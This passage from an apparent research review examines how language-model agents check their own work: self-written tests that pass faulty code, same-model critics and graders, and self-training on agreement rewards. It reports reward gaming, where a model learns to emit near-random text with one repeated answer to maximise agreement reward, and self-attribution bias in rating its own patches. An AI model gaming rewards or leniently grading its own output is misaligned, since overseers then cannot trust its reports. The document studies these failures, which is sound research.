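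The models relied heavily on the code when they could see it. Adding the faulty program to the task description lowered fault detection by 13.2 percentage points, and then removing the description lowered it by only 1.9 more. Asking the models to reason first, or to answer questions meant to check their tests, did not bring detection back to the description-only level. With these questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but still detected fewer faults than it did from the description alone.

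The tests written from the description detected the most faults even though they often triggered the fewest. This suggests the main weakness was in the expected results rather than the inputs.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found a much wider gap between triggering a fault (making the program go wrong) and detecting it (reporting the fault). They collected 6,066 hard faults from model-written programs and used models to write the tests as well. Depending on how they selected the tests, these triggered 32–39% of the faults on average but detected only 1–2%.

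The models then worked out the expected results from the task description, without seeing the program. Detection rose by about 6.6 points on average, so seeing the faulty code was only part of the problem.

Some tests require buggy behavior, so a corrected program would fail them. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that saw buggy code wrote an average of 138 tests that required the bug and 104 that exposed it, while most of their tests did neither.

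These figures do not show how many bugs the models missed because of a shared belief. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), model-written tests even caught a larger share of the bugs in model-written code than in human-written code. The models' errors were much more alike than the human errors, so the tests may have covered the mistakes that models commonly make. The human bugs may also have been harder to find. Either way, tests that catch common mistakes can still miss errors that come from misreading the task.

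Self-written tests also fail correct programs. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o, revise their programs after running tests the models had written themselves. On basic problems, when a test failed, the program was more often correct than wrong. GPT-4o had solved 92.1% of one set at the first attempt, so few of its programs were wrong. Revising this way showed more promise on competition problems, where more first attempts were wrong.

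### A false statement in both prompts

The source of a shared error is hard to identify in the studies above. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced one by adding a false sentence to programming tasks, for example that a list was already sorted, while leaving the real tests unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and the software chose the one that passed the most model-written tests.

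The false sentence made the tests less thorough. On one benchmark, the share of list tests that used an unsorted list fell from 40.6% to 21.8% for the largest Qwen model tested. A true but irrelevant sentence had little effect. With the false sentence, the chosen program was correct less often in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 8.4 percentage points.

In one task, the answer depended on how many even numbers a list contained. The program that the software chose found the first even number and assumed that everything after it was even too. The model-written tests contained no list that mixed odd and even numbers in a way that would expose the error. One of the other 63 programs checked every number and was correct.

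To check whether the tests were partly responsible, He and colleagues kept the same programs and removed the false sentence only from the test writer's prompt. The software then overlooked an available correct program less often, by 2.9 to 7.9 points depending on which model wrote the tests. With the sentence still in place, going from 5 tests to 30 made no difference on one benchmark and reduced these mistakes by 2.6 points on another. Like repeated votes from one critic, the extra tests mostly had the same gap.

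Prompting the reviewer to look for fragile programs, without relying on the false sentence, worked better. It raised the share of correct choices from 77.0% to 81.8%, while extra tests raised it to 78.0%. Perfect choices would have raised it to about 90%.

An executor can fairly be defended for writing a program that relies on a sorted list when the task says the list is sorted, but that doesn't excuse a system whose own proposer wrote the false sentence. The experiment tested only errors in the prompt, not false beliefs in a model's weights, and used small or older models.

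### OpenSkill's tests and the real ones

A model could avoid some of these problems by basing its tests on outside documents. In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this. The agent starts with a task, the task's files and access to the web, but no worked examples or feedback. It then writes skills (instructions and scripts for doing the task).

The system first uses Google's Gemini to find background material. It then runs a second search for facts that could serve as checks, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or a published example with a known answer. The agent drafts one to four skills and uses them to attempt the task. A verifier in a separate session then writes up to 60 exact tests. The verifier has access to the task, the retrieved facts and the agent's output files, but not the agent's code, reasoning or conversation. If a test fails,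 the agent revises the skills, for up to three rounds.

The same model writes the skills and the tests, Claude Opus 4.6 in one version and GPT-5.2 in the other. Gemini retrieves documents and helps decide whether a failure calls for another search. The verifier therefore has a fresh context and some outside evidence, but it shares its weights with the agent it checks.

Yan and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with the real tests on 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of practical work in fields such as software, finance and health. A task earned a reward only if the work passed every real test. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

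| | Earned a reward | Earned nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the self-made tests | 33 (39.29%) | 25 (29.76%) | 58 (69.05%) |
| Failed the self-made tests | 8 (9.52%) | 18 (21.43%) | 26 (30.95%) |
| Total | 41 (48.81%) | 43 (51.19%) | 84 |

Of the 58 tasks that passed the self-made tests, 25 earned nothing, so 43% of the accepted work was wrong. The tests accepted 80.5% of the correct work and 58% of the wrong work. A pass raised the chance of a reward only from 48.8% to 56.9%. The test results therefore gave only a little information about correctness, though a relationship this strong would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.035).

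This is close to the missing measurement of how much accepted work later fails an independent check, but people set the tasks, so it doesn't include errors a model would make in proposing them. The comparison is also slightly indirect, because the verifier judged files from the session that created the skills, while the real tests judged new attempts that used those skills. Some of the 25 cases may be good work that the agent failed to repeat.

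The false passes were of different kinds:

- Twelve were near-misses. The work passed 81% of the real tests on average but failed a few unusual cases.
- Eleven were partly correct, with an average of 52%. For example, a file might have the right format but the wrong numbers.
- Two were completely wrong. One was a search for similar chemicals and the other a translation between programming languages. Yan and colleagues concluded that the verifier did not know enough about either subject to write useful tests.

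If the near-misses counted as successes, the share of accepted tasks that were wrong would fall to 22% (13 of 58). But a few unusual cases can matter for an agent that keeps its skills, because a later task may depend on one of them.

The eight false failures had less to do with judgment. In five, the verifier's tests did not run properly, and in the other three, the work passed 89–97% of the tests but not all.

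### Covering a test's purpose

Yan and colleagues view the verifier more favourably. They report that its tests covered 88.9% of the purposes of the real tests, and conclude that its results follow the true ones closely enough for it to control skill creation by itself.

The 88.9% comes from 15 randomly chosen tasks with 135 real tests. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the self-made tests covered the purpose of each real test, such as checking that a number was accurate, and found that they did for 120. But a test can have the right purpose and the wrong expected result, as with the test that checks the number of days of leave and expects 4.

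Even if every expected result were correct, the verifier could still miss failures, because a solution must pass every real test and the verifier covered only 88.9% of them. The 15 tasks averaged nine real tests each. If each test had an independent 88.9% chance of being covered, the verifier would cover all nine on only about 35% of tasks. The true share is probably higher because uncovered tests tend to cluster in the same tasks, but the 88.9% figure doesn't measure it. One of the two models that wrote the system's tests also judged which tests matched, so it may have counted too many matches.

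The verifier wrote a median of 3.4 times as many tests per task as the people who made the benchmark. Most of the extra tests checked formats, data types and boundary cases, so they would not reveal a wrong number in a well-formed file.

With Opus 4.6, the system's skills still raised the average score on SkillsBench from 25.5% to 43.6%, close to the 44.5% achieved with skills written by people. These scores come from the real tests, but they do not isolate the verifier's contribution, because the retrieved documents also helped.

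Yan and colleagues tested the verifier and the documents separately and together on SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning. Skills written with neither scored 74.5%. Adding the verifier raised the score to 80.8%, adding the documents raised it to 80.6%, and adding both raised it to 82.7%. But Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% with no skills, so most of the verifier's benefit on this benchmark came from repairing skills that had made the model worse.

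The score fell as the limit on revision rounds rose, from 82.7% with three rounds to 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten, which is lower than with no skills. The researchers attribute the decline to skills that fit the self-made tests too closely. That is plausible, because an agent that keeps revising until it passes a wrong test has to make correct work wrong, but the experiment did not examine which revisions caused the decline.

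The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how isolated the verifier was. One appendix says the system never consulted the real tests while it built skills. Another says the verifier received a single pass-or-fail result from the real tests when it returned to write deeper tests of its own. If the verifier did receive that result, a fully isolated verifier might do worse than these figures suggest.

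### A valid plan for the wrong task

A formal solver gives a stronger guarantee than a set of tests, but only about the problem it receives. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to turn planning tasks written in ordinary language into formal specifications. Each specification lists the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal, and the solver then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

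Suppose the task is to put block A on block B and block B on block C. If the model leaves the second condition out of its specification, the solver may find a plan that puts A on B but leaves B on the table. This plan satisfies the specification but not the task. The mistranslated theorems in Lean had the same problem.

Let S be the share of tasks for which the solver finds a plan (solvability), and K the share for which that plan is also correct for the original task (correctness). Then

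S − K = probability that the solver finds a plan and the plan is wrong

This gap is the rate of false passes across all attempts. Dividing it by S gives the share of accepted work that is wrong.

The model also acts as a Judge, which gives each specification a score from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that

average difference between the Judge's score and true correctness ≤ ε + δ

Here correctness is 1 for a correct plan and 0 otherwise, δ is the largest difference between the Judge's score and the solver's verdict, and ε is an upper limit on how often the solver's verdict differs from true correctness. The theorem holds because a Judge that stays close to the solver is usually right if the solver is usually right about the task. But it assumes that the solver is rarely wrong, which is in doubt when a model writes its own specification.

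In support of this assumption, the researchers cite earlier experiments in which the gap was typically well below 10 points. Their own results show that training can make it larger:

| System, all using Qwen2.5-7B | Solver found a plan | Plan was also correct | Gap (points) | Share of solved tasks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, without training | 34.8% | 27.1% | 7.7 | 22.1% |
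| Training on solver success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 14.2 | 35.7% |
| Full system | 70.8% | 66.3% | 4.5 | 6.4% |

The solver found more plans with training on solver success alone than with prompting, but fewer of them were correct. The most common error, a weakened goal, accounted for 38.4% of the wrong specifications that the solver accepted. The theorem only requires ε to be below 0.5, which is compatible with a gap of 14.2 points, yet more than a third of the accepted plans were wrong.

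The full system also learned only from the solver, but its gap was much smaller. When the Judge was added to a version that could already repair failed specifications, the share of solved tasks that were wrong fell from 33.3% to 6.4%. The theorem does not explain this improvement. Zhang and colleagues trained the Judge to predict the solver's verdict, so a perfect Judge would give the top score to every specification the solver accepts, including one with a weakened goal.

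The Judge gave accepted specifications an average score of 0.76 if they matched the task and 0.48 if they did not. It was useful because its scores differed from the verdicts it had learned to predict. It may have scored the mismatched specifications lower because they resembled ones the solver rejects, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

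## What happens when wrong verdicts are stored or trained on

A false pass does more damage when the system keeps acting on it after the task is over. An agent with a skill library can store the faulty program and reuse it, and training on the false pass can make the same mistake more likely in later attempts.

### One false pass in a skill library

In the earlier example, Voyager sets the task of killing a zombie and GPT-4's program finds no zombie, but the critic passes the attempt because of rotten flesh left over from a previous fight.

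Under Voyager's documented design, the program then enters the skill library, and the software can supply it to the executor for a similar task. The executor's prompt encourages GPT-4 to build complex functions out of simpler ones, so a new program may call the faulty one. The proposer's next prompt lists killing a zombie as a completed task.

The consequences are less certain, because Wang and colleagues did not trace what happened to any wrongly accepted program. The proposer uses the lists of completed and failed tasks to judge what the agent can already do. A false pass therefore probably makes the proposer less likely to set the same task again and more likely to set harder tasks that depend on that task. Voyager's accurate retrieval does not filter out faulty programs, because a search that matches descriptions will find them as easily as working ones.

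Later tasks can expose the fault. If a new program needs an item that a stored program was supposed to obtain, the game reports the shortage, and GPT-4 has up to four rounds to work around it. But the paper doesn't describe retesting or removing the stored program afterward, so the same fault can waste rounds again.

Voyager's library as a whole was useful, even to a different agent. On its own, AutoGPT failed all four new tasks in every run. With the library, it made a compass in two runs out of three, and a diamond pickaxe and a golden sword in one run each. This would be unlikely if most of the stored programs were broken, but a smaller share could have been broken.

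A small share of faulty programs matters more when programs build on each other. If 8% of the library is faulty, as in the earlier example without a shared belief, a program that calls three independently chosen stored programs has a 22% chance of calling at least one faulty one. If 20% is faulty, as in the example with a shared belief, the chance is 49%. The harm could be smaller if the game exposes faults in time, or larger if many programs call the same faulty program.

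### Evidence from other libraries

Researchers have measured the benefit of checking skills more often than the harm from wrong checks. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) concludes that libraries with some real test for new skills usually do better than libraries that accept whatever the agent proposes. In two of the systems it covers, success on later tasks fell when the developers switched off the checks that maintain the library. These comparisons are good evidence that a check helps, but they don't show how much of the benefit disappears when the critic shares the executor's mistakes.

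Many skill libraries also grow without correcting what they already contain. *Skill-V* (2026) describes a system that records when each skill should apply and revises that record when it conflicts with the outcome of a task. Its agent succeeded on 95.3% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 85.9% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The outcomes come from the simulators, so the system has an outside check on its repairs.

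*SkillsBench*, the benchmark that OpenSkill used, directly tests skills that models write for themselves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to write down useful procedures before attempting each task. The agents' pass rate averaged 1.3 percentage points lower than with no skills. Jiang and colleagues cite this figure in their survey and suggest that such skills contain incorrect or overly specific rules.

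A later version of the experiment used newer models and two separate sessions. The model wrote skills in the first session without solving the task, and the same model attempted the task with those skills in the second. The table compares the results with those from attempts without skills and attempts with curated skills, which people had reviewed.

| Agent | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Curated skills |
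|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models' own skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. A few trials are missing, but they could explain at most about 3 points of any drop.

In both versions, the model wrote the skills before anyone had attempted the task, and no critic decided which ones to keep, so neither version isolates the critic's errors. Li and colleagues examined runs with especially large differences and found that some of the loss was unrelated to wrong content. In ten of twelve runs with Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In a run with Claude Code, the agent spent so much of the session writing the skill that it never produced an answer.

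In other runs, the second session did pick up an error from the skill. One task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The model's skill stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. In both attempts, the new session ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warned against assuming millimetres. However, the benchmark's developers later changed the test to accept the millimetre interpretation as well, which makes this a less clear example of an error.

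A stored skill can also include a faulty check. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, the model wrote a script with limits for plausible results. The limits were so loose that the script's own implausible output passed.

A skill library can affect an answer even when the agent opens none of its skills, because the agent still sees their descriptions. In *The Regression Tax* (2026), an agent without a library correctly answered 37.7% to a question about average customs duties around 1940. With each of three libraries available, it answered 38.757% without opening a skill. This suggests that a misleading description could affect tasks on which the agent never runs the faulty program, though the experiment did not test wrong verdicts.

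False failures can damage a skill library too. Yan and colleagues' system keeps the latest revision of a skill, even if an earlier version passed more of the tests it made itself, so a wrong test can make it lose a working skill.

### Training with and without a filter

When a system trains one model on its own verdicts, a mistake can affect the tasks the model proposes as well as its answers.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested when this kind of training remains stable, using one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both proposer and executor. The proposer writes a Python function and an input for it, and the executor predicts what the program will print. Running the program gives the true output.

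A filter runs each task's program twice and adds the task to the training collection only if the program works and gives the same output both times. With the filter off, any proposal in a readable format gets in.

The researchers also varied the rewards. In some runs, the executor earned 1 for predicting the true output and 0 otherwise. In others, its reward depended only on agreement among its own answers. The executor answered each question 16 times, and

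reward for an answer = number of the 16 answers that match it / 16

The count includes the answer itself, so an answer that appears only once earns 1/16, and an answer that all 16 attempts share earns 1.

The proposer's reward was 1 minus the executor's accuracy on eight further attempts, so it was higher for harder tasks. One version measured accuracy against the program's true output, and the other against the output the proposer had claimed for it.

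The table gives results for Python and for a simpler language the researchers designed. The model started at about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the simpler language.

| Proposer's reward based on | Executor's reward based on | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simpler language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outputs | True outputs | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True outputs | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
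| Claimed outputs | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, accuracy with the filter reached 0.67 to 0.71 under every combination of rewards tested, and agreement worked almost as well as true outputs. Without the filter, accuracy collapsed to 0.007 or lower, even when the executor's reward used true outputs.

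### How agreement rises while accuracy falls

Suppose a program prints 12, and the executor gives 16 answers, of which six are 12 and ten are 10. Each correct answer earns 6/16, or 0.375, and each wrong one earns 0.625. Training compares these rewards with the group's average, about 0.53, so it makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. Once all 16 answers are 10, each earns the full reward and none scores above the average, so training on that question no longer pushes the model towards any other answer.

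Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the agreement reward and the executor's true accuracy. In the two Python runs that used agreement without a filter, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 training steps, which means the executor's answers almost always agreed with each other and were almost always wrong.

The filter prevented this without checking any of the executor's answers. It probably worked because a clear program has only one right output, so correct predictions agree with each other, while wrong ones can differ. A program whose output changes from run to run has no single right answer, but the executor can still earn the full reward by always giving the same answer.

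Without the filter, rewards based on true outputs failed for another reason. The proposer began writing programs whose output depended on arbitrary ordering, how decimal numbers were displayed, or side effects. The output from a single run was then a poor standard for judging a prediction, so the executor learned very little from the reward.

When the executor was rewarded for agreement and the filter was off, accuracy in Python collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a proposer writes clearer programs, which let the executor settle on a shared answer more quickly. True outputs affect which tasks are chosen but not the executor's reward, so they don't correct a wrong consensus.

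The experiment did not test this explanation, which seems to conflict with the paper's other claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The two runs also differed only in speed, since both ended near zero. But in the simpler language, the run whose proposer used true outputs ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 compared with 0.18.

### A language without ambiguous outputs

The simpler language helps separate the causes of the collapse. The model had already been trained on a great deal of Python, and Python programs can have ambiguous outputs. The simpler language was new to the model and has only 15 operations and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression in it gives exactly one whole number. For example, MAX(ADD(x, 2), y) is 5 when x is 3 and y is 4.

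With the filter off, an executor that learned from true outputs stayed near its starting accuracy in this language, so the collapse of such executors in Python probably came from ambiguous programs. An executor that learned from agreement still got much worse, so ambiguity and familiarity with Python cannot fully explain its collapse. However, the unfiltered tasks could include expressions with no answer, such as those that divide by zero.

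Each run's accuracy in the second, simpler language comes from 150 test questions. With that many questions, the large drops are unlikely to be due to chance, but the gains with the filter, from 0.53 to between 0.60 and 0.63, could be. The results in this language are therefore better evidence about collapse than about learning.

### The warning at 5% leakage

Pu and colleagues next changed the filter to admit a set percentage of the programs that failed its test. In these Python runs, the executor's reward used agreement and the proposer's used claimed outputs. When the filter admitted 5% of failing programs, the gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on a separate test of the same skill barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668.

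Accuracy on that test collapsed from 0.651 at 20% leakage to 0.004 at 40%. The collapse was not visible in the average on a broader mix of coding tests, which was 0.329 at 40% leakage, still slightly above the model's starting average.

The gap was a useful early warning, but developers can calculate it only if they have the true answers. If a system recorded only agreement, the same change would look like progress.

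The share of bad tasks in the training data depends on both the leakage rate and the fraction of proposals that fail the test. In the notation used earlier, the leaky filter is a critic with g = 1 and b equal to the leakage rate. If half of all proposals fail, 5% leakage makes 4.8% of the admitted tasks bad. If nine in ten fail, the same leakage makes 31% of them bad. A proposer that starts producing more bad tasks can therefore raise their share of the training data even if the filter stays the same.

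This feedback may make wrong verdicts more harmful than when people supply the tasks. For fixed tasks, Pu and colleagues cite work by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in which a model kept most of the benefit of training when up to 15% of the verdicts were wrong. That threshold applies to a grader that gives wrong rewards, so it is not directly comparable to the threshold for a filter that admits bad tasks.

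The damage from a given amount of leakage was also hard to predict. In one run, the researchers used the strict filter for 150 steps and then allowed 5% leakage. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 in the strict run. The loss of accuracy was much larger than in the run with 5% leakage from the beginning.

Pu and colleagues conclude that controlling the training data matters more than designing the reward. For agents that grade themselves, their results support the narrower conclusion that self-grading stayed stable in this experiment because tasks had to pass an outside check, running the programs, before entering training. Many tasks have no equivalent check. Multi-Agent Evolve, for example, relied on the model's own ratings to keep out badly written questions.

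Even with the filter, the model's progress also stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new tasks were suitable to train on, and the executor had already practised enough on the old ones.

### Early gains from self-training

Training can collapse even when the tasks are well posed. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used maths problems with known answers, so there was no proposer to write ambiguous ones, and hid the answers from the training process. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, typically answered each problem 32 times and earned a reward of 1 for every answer that matched the most common one.

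At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new competition problems with each of three training collections. With two of them, peak accuracy was about as high as with training on the true answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems, the model peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the final accuracy achieved with true answers, then got much worse.

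The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the full reward because all the answers agree, even though they have almost nothing to do with the questions.

The early gains are real, but the same training can also entrench mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 60 problems. On another 40, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer more often. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, its average accuracy rises from 48% to 60%, but it now gets those 40 problems wrong every time. Shafayat and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

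Some changes to the training method delayed or prevented the collapse. In one version, the original model labelled all the problems before training, and the labels never changed. Training was much more stable and produced similar gains. The wrong labels remained, but the model could no longer make an answer count as correct just by repeating it.

Another version used only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. The researchers could select these without true answers by choosing the problems on which the original model's answers agreed most often. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data and reached a level comparable to training on all of DAPO with true answers. However, a problem also looks easy by this measure if the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

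### Collapse with an outside grader

A collapse does not prove that the verdicts were wrong. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models to solve programming problems, with a grader that ran their code. One model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. This was a single run, but Lin found the same rise and fall in shorter runs with different random seeds and two model sizes.

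Lin attributes the collapse to training that went on too long and narrowed the model's programs to a few patterns that had earned rewards. The usual method of keeping a model close to an earlier version did not prevent the collapse. Changing how training used the rewards improved results over a series of runs, but accuracy still fell about 17 points from its peak in each run.

Researchers can use the reward to tell this kind of collapse from one caused by self-grading. In Lin's runs, the grader measured success directly, so the reward fell with the success rate. When Shafayat and colleagues used agreement as the reward, the reward rose while accuracy fell.

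The difference affects which version of a model developers should keep. When Lin resumed training from the version saved at step 50, the success rate was 81% after 20 more steps, but it was zero when training resumed from the version saved at step 150. The grader's scores could identify the better starting point, but a system that chose the version with the highest self-agreement could pick one that had already collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their true answers, and using the model's accuracy on those to decide when to stop training.

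## Separating the roles while keeping the same model

Developers often respond to these problems by dividing the work among several agents that all use one model. A critic with its own name and prompt can still share most of what misled the executor. Separating the roles can involve up to five changes:

- A new instruction tells the critic to behave differently, for example as a strict reviewer.
- A fresh context keeps the executor's conversation and reasoning from the critic.
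- Hiding the author means not telling the critic whose work it is judging.
- Different information gives the critic evidence the executor lacked, or withholds something the executor had.
- A reward for finding faults trains the critic to judge well.

The table shows which of the four sources of shared error each change could remove in principle.

| Change | Difficulty of the task | False beliefs | Shared context | Favour for own output |
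|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Fresh context | No | No | Yes, except what the critic still receives | Partly |
| Hidden author | No | No | No | Partly |
| Different information | Sometimes | Only if it comes from outside the model | Partly | No |
| Reward for finding faults | Sometimes | Only if the reward reflects true verdicts | No | Possibly |

### A new instruction

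Kim's *SIEVE*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, tested six small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It compared no check, a naive self-check, a check in a separate role, and a check by a stronger outside judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

The naive check did not improve any model's accuracy on GSM8K. Qwen3.5-4B lost 15.5 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B lost less. The two smaller losses could be due to chance, and so could the apparent gains of Gemma models on HumanEval. The abstract gives no separate figure for the role-separated check, so these results don't show whether a new role helps.

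The outside judge was also unreliable. With the same prompt, it rejected between 0% and 14.4% of correct GSM8K answers, depending on which model wrote them. It also approved as many as 89.5% of the wrong answers from a Gemma model. That worst-case figure may be based on few wrong answers, since a strong model gets most GSM8K questions right.

The earlier example, in which a shared false belief causes 150 of the executor's 300 failures, shows why a stricter instruction has limited value. Suppose the stricter instruction cuts the critic's approval of the other 150 failures from 20% to 10%, and its approval of good work from 95% to 90%. If the critic still approves 90% of the failures caused by the shared belief, the share of accepted work that is wrong falls only from 19.9% to 19.2%.

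### A fresh context

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial version of this change, in which a separate grader works in its own context window so that the agent's reasoning does not influence it. *Define outcomes*, the feature's documentation, gives much the same reason. The reason is plausible, but to measure the effect, researchers need to show the grader the same work both in the agent's context and in a separate one.

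In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rate its own patches, which are code changes meant to fix a reported problem. GPT-5 rated each patch in the same response that wrote it, in a follow-up turn, or in a new context. A patch counted as correct if it passed the software project's tests.

The researchers measured how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. It was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in a follow-up turn and 0.89 in the same response, so GPT-5 put about 1%, 8% and 11% of such pairs in the wrong order. Its ratings of incorrect patches rose more than its ratings of correct ones, which would produce false passes.

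Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's patches, with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the software presented them as Claude's own earlier output. In this test, the shared conversation did harm only when the model had written the work itself. A developer who tests a critic on stored examples from another model could therefore miss the problem. Tsui's benchmark showed a similar gap with inserted errors, whereas the errors in this test were the model's own.

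A critic can rank every success above every failure and still approve many failures if its pass mark is too low. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore doesn't guarantee that a critic will reject failures, even though it seems to indicate few shared beliefs. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failures on code tests, though their tasks and measure differed from those behind the 0.99 result.

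Evidence from reviews of longer work is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean. Each contained five planted errors. Claude then reviewed them under four conditions, three times each.

In the table, precision is the share of reported faults that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are.

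| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single review in the same session was only 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

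Song had originally reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives, based on the first run, in which the fresh session had an F1 of 37.2%. It scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. Song also excluded one same-session run after finding that 92% of its fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, all three differences would have been statistically significant.

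The experiment may also understate the benefit of a fresh session. Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation probably contained none of the reasoning behind them. The scoring adds more uncertainty because software matched reported faults to planted errors by line number and keywords, and counted real but unplanted faults as false alarms.

A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), compared which errors the reviews found. Of the errors found by either review in a pair, both found 59.9% on average when one review used a fresh session and the other used the same session, and 52.2% when both used fresh sessions. Changing the session did not noticeably change which errors Claude caught. This overlap was lower between Claude's reviews and those by other models, at 37–46% on average, though it also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds.

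A fresh context removes only the shared errors that the conversation caused. Suppose a misleading remark in the conversation causes 50 of the 150 shared failures in the earlier example, and a false belief in the weights causes the other 100. A critic without that remark in its context approves the 50 at the ordinary 20% rate, but still approves 90% of the other 100. The share of accepted work that is wrong falls from 19.9% to 16.4%, which is still about twice the 8.3% in the example without shared errors.

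*QED*, a system for writing mathematical proofs, originally used the same model to write and check proofs in separate calls. According to *QED* (2026), the checker often missed subtle flaws because it shared the prover's reasoning tendencies. The paper bases this on the developers' experience and gives no error rate. OpenSkill's tests, which also came from a separate session, accepted 58% of the wrong work.

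### What copies of a model still share

Researchers can also study what a fresh context leaves in place by comparing copies of a model that never see each other's output. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) did this in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. In their version, each player follows one of two hidden conventions. Under convention A, a hint about colour means "play the newest card this touches", and a hint about rank means "keep these cards". Convention B reverses the two meanings.

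Five language models read transcripts of the first two rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention. Each model answered four times per game, and the researchers calculated how often three copies misread the same teammate.

The first three columns of figures cover teammates who had received a hint, which was the only evidence about their convention. The last column covers all teammates and adjusts for difficulty.

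| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Joint errors relative to the difficulty estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.66 |

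A single copy of Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as a single copy of GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies failed together more than half as often. Beaumaster and Schrater express this as the number of independent observers that the three copies are worth:

log(probability that all three are wrong) / log(probability that one is wrong)

The result is 3 if the copies fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. It was 1.64 for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.11 for Opus 5.5.

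The copies may fail together because some teammates are hard for any model to read, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. To account for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which the chance of an error depends only on the teammate's difficulty and the language model's accuracy. Difficulty alone explained most of the association between the copies' errors, since it predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if the errors were independent.

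The last column shows the actual rate of joint errors divided by that prediction. A ratio between 0.90 and 1.12 could be due to chance, so GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 showed no excess. Copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as predicted from difficulty.

This excess could have come from a bias toward the label "A" rather than a false belief about the hints. About a quarter of the teammates had received no hint, and for them most answers were "A", the convention listed first in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the definitions of A and B, the models mostly kept choosing "A". But the shared errors on teammates with hints remained, and three copies were still worth only 1.08 to 1.51 observers.

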